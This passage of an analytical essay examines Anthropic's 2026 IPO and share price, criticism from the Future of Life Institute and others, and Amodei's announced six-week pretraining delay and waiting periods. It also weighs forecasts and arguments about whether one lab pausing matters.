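Anthropic's prospectus contained material for both reactions. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) accuses the company of boasting to investors that self-improvement is its "competitive advantage". Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, reports that the same prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". That warning is poor evidence about Anthropic's sincerity either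 way, because companies list a wide range of risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits.

The IPO went ahead on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the most on record, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The share price has changed a lot since.

| Date in 2026 | Price of a share |
|---|---|
| 19 November, issue price | $83 |
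| 19 November, first day of trading | Above $111 at first, then about $97 |
| 24 November | Below $83 |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 |
| 4 December, early trading | A record $124.17, then $114.44 |

Investors valued Anthropic at more than $1.3 trillion on its first day of trading, well above the $965 billion of May but far below the $2 trillion people had once expected. An analyst quoted in Dina's *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (2026) called the 24 November fall "the real price discovery". The latest prices come from a Chinese business report, 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026).

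These prices don't reliably show the effect of fear of AI, because investors were already anxious about the debt behind data centres, and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia had resigned in a scandal a week before the flotation. But months of talk about extinction did not prevent a record sale, so such talk is not commercially fatal. Seymour's claim that talk of doom has not hurt business holds up, though the stronger claim that it helped remains unproven.

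A reputation for caution is a more plausible commercial asset than fear, and Amodei more or less describes it as one. He writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice, and that customers and the media sometimes respond similarly. Rivals then copy the practice to keep up, which he calls the "Race to the Top". If he is right, Anthropic profits from being seen as careful, so every careful act is open to the suspicion that it was done for show, even if the company is entirely sincere.

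### What Anthropic did next

In July employees of several AI companies published an open letter asking for ways to pace frontier development. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, in Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, reports that Anthropic supported the letter and cited the June paper, and that the signatories included Amodei, Clark and Kaplan. Signing a letter is easy, but by early September there had also been some temporary changes of pace. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that these were "a good first step", but he wanted predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify instead of ad hoc decisions.

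Later that month, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly. He acknowledged that Anthropic's warnings had brought accusations of hype and regulatory capture. The response was not what Giansiracusa had predicted. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, Goertzel (2026), a veteran AI researcher, recounted that Musk and Altman quickly co-signed the essay, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did so more cautiously, and the White House pushed back. Signing the essay did not ensure a slowdown, and Goertzel considered the plan bound to fail. He attributed Amodei's part in it to self-deception.

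The essay also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access much like an employee's, as METR staff there already have. Amodei compared these evaluators to bank regulators, but Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank regulators are effective because a government can punish a bank that ignores them. He adds that Amodei was very concerned, but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". This criticism has some force, because Anthropic could have chosen to delay the IPO, and doing so would have eased the commercial pressure that Amodei blames for a race to the bottom. But the money from the IPO also pays for the computing power that keeps Anthropic in the race, and Amodei thinks the company can do more good there than outside it.

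On 18 November, the day before trading began, the Future of Life Institute publicised a statement urging people to "curb Anthropic's political influence" and reject its "reckless bid for technological dominance". The institute campaigns against extreme risks from technology, and in 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a pause that no AI developer observed. The new statement's signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the writer Rutger Bregman, co-founders of xAI and Hugging Face, and Nobel laureates. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, accused Anthropic of being two-faced, warning the public about self-improvement while going "pedal-to-the-metal" in private.

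Much of the evidence for the second face is public. The securities filing disclosed that Anthropic might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatic acceleration, and the June paper opened by reporting that the company was handing over more of AI development to AI. The institute does cite one private document, a leaked 2023 pitch to investors that promised an algorithm for "AI self-teaching". The contradiction it describes is therefore largely a policy that Anthropic has stated openly and that many people find indefensible.

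The statement also contradicts much of the earlier criticism. Giansiracusa saw no cause for concern, and Riedl saw hype, but Tegmark and his fellow founder Anthony Aguirre believe the danger is real and that Anthropic is making it worse. If they are right, the June paper did not exaggerate the danger enough to be misleading advertising, and Anthropic's conduct is much worse than hype.

### The November delay

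On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wrote that the company wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to copy the model. No incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

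Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* on a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The model suggests that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, an estimate Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Other research continues during the delay, and its results can go into the AI model when training starts.

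Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because they are measuring different things. Anthropic could lose customers by going six weeks without a new model, even if the delay hardly changes when the world has to deal with dangerous AI. The June paper makes the same argument about a pause by one company. Marcus's charge no longer fits, because Anthropic has now done something that may be expensive, though it achieved very little of what a joint pause was meant to.

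Anthropic also announced that, as an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that drew attention to this gap. Lifland expects the waiting periods to matter more than the delay in pretraining.

| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
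| A 14-day wait, kept up throughout a period of rapid progress | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and of nearly all office work about 4 weeks later |
| A 60–90 day wait, from January 2027 | The same milestones arrive about 2 months and 3.5–5 months later |

These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty, and they would shrink if Anthropic dropped the experiment after one attempt.

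In the same essay, Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement in June that it would be good to have the option. He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes safe development is possible. A verified international pause would deal with the first, but the other two would still apply, so a reader could reasonably doubt that Anthropic would take the option if it became available. On this point, the essay strengthens Marcus and Giansiracusa's argument. Amodei adds, however, that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. Lifland rejects Amodei's view of a pause and wants one as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China.

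In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Roger Dearnaley defended Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. If AI has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds the decisive system and a 60% chance when a rival does, then stopping leaves the chance at 60%, while staying in the race with a one-in-three chance of winning raises it to about 67%. A company that was terrified of AI could therefore still rationally keep building it.

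Amodei partly concedes a weak point in the argument when he writes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". If Anthropic's presence makes everyone hurry, and this lowers the chance of a good outcome by more than seven percentage points, Anthropic should stop. The argument also assumes that Anthropic is safer than its rivals. Every developer can believe that about itself, and if they all do, they will all keep going for the same reason.

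Investors did not seem to mind the delay. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although share prices can move for many reasons on a single day. If the market was rewarding caution, the delay hurt Anthropic less than Amodei implied. Another commenter, Archimedes, wondered whether Anthropic had given up anything, since it might have just finished pretraining other models and had other uses for the computing power. Outsiders cannot tell from the essay, and Anthropic was asking for trust on a question where the June paper had insisted on verification. METR's staff inside the company may be able to check. Amodei has said that the delay will be extended if safety has not improved enough by January, and a longer delay would be harder to mistake for an ordinary gap between training runs.
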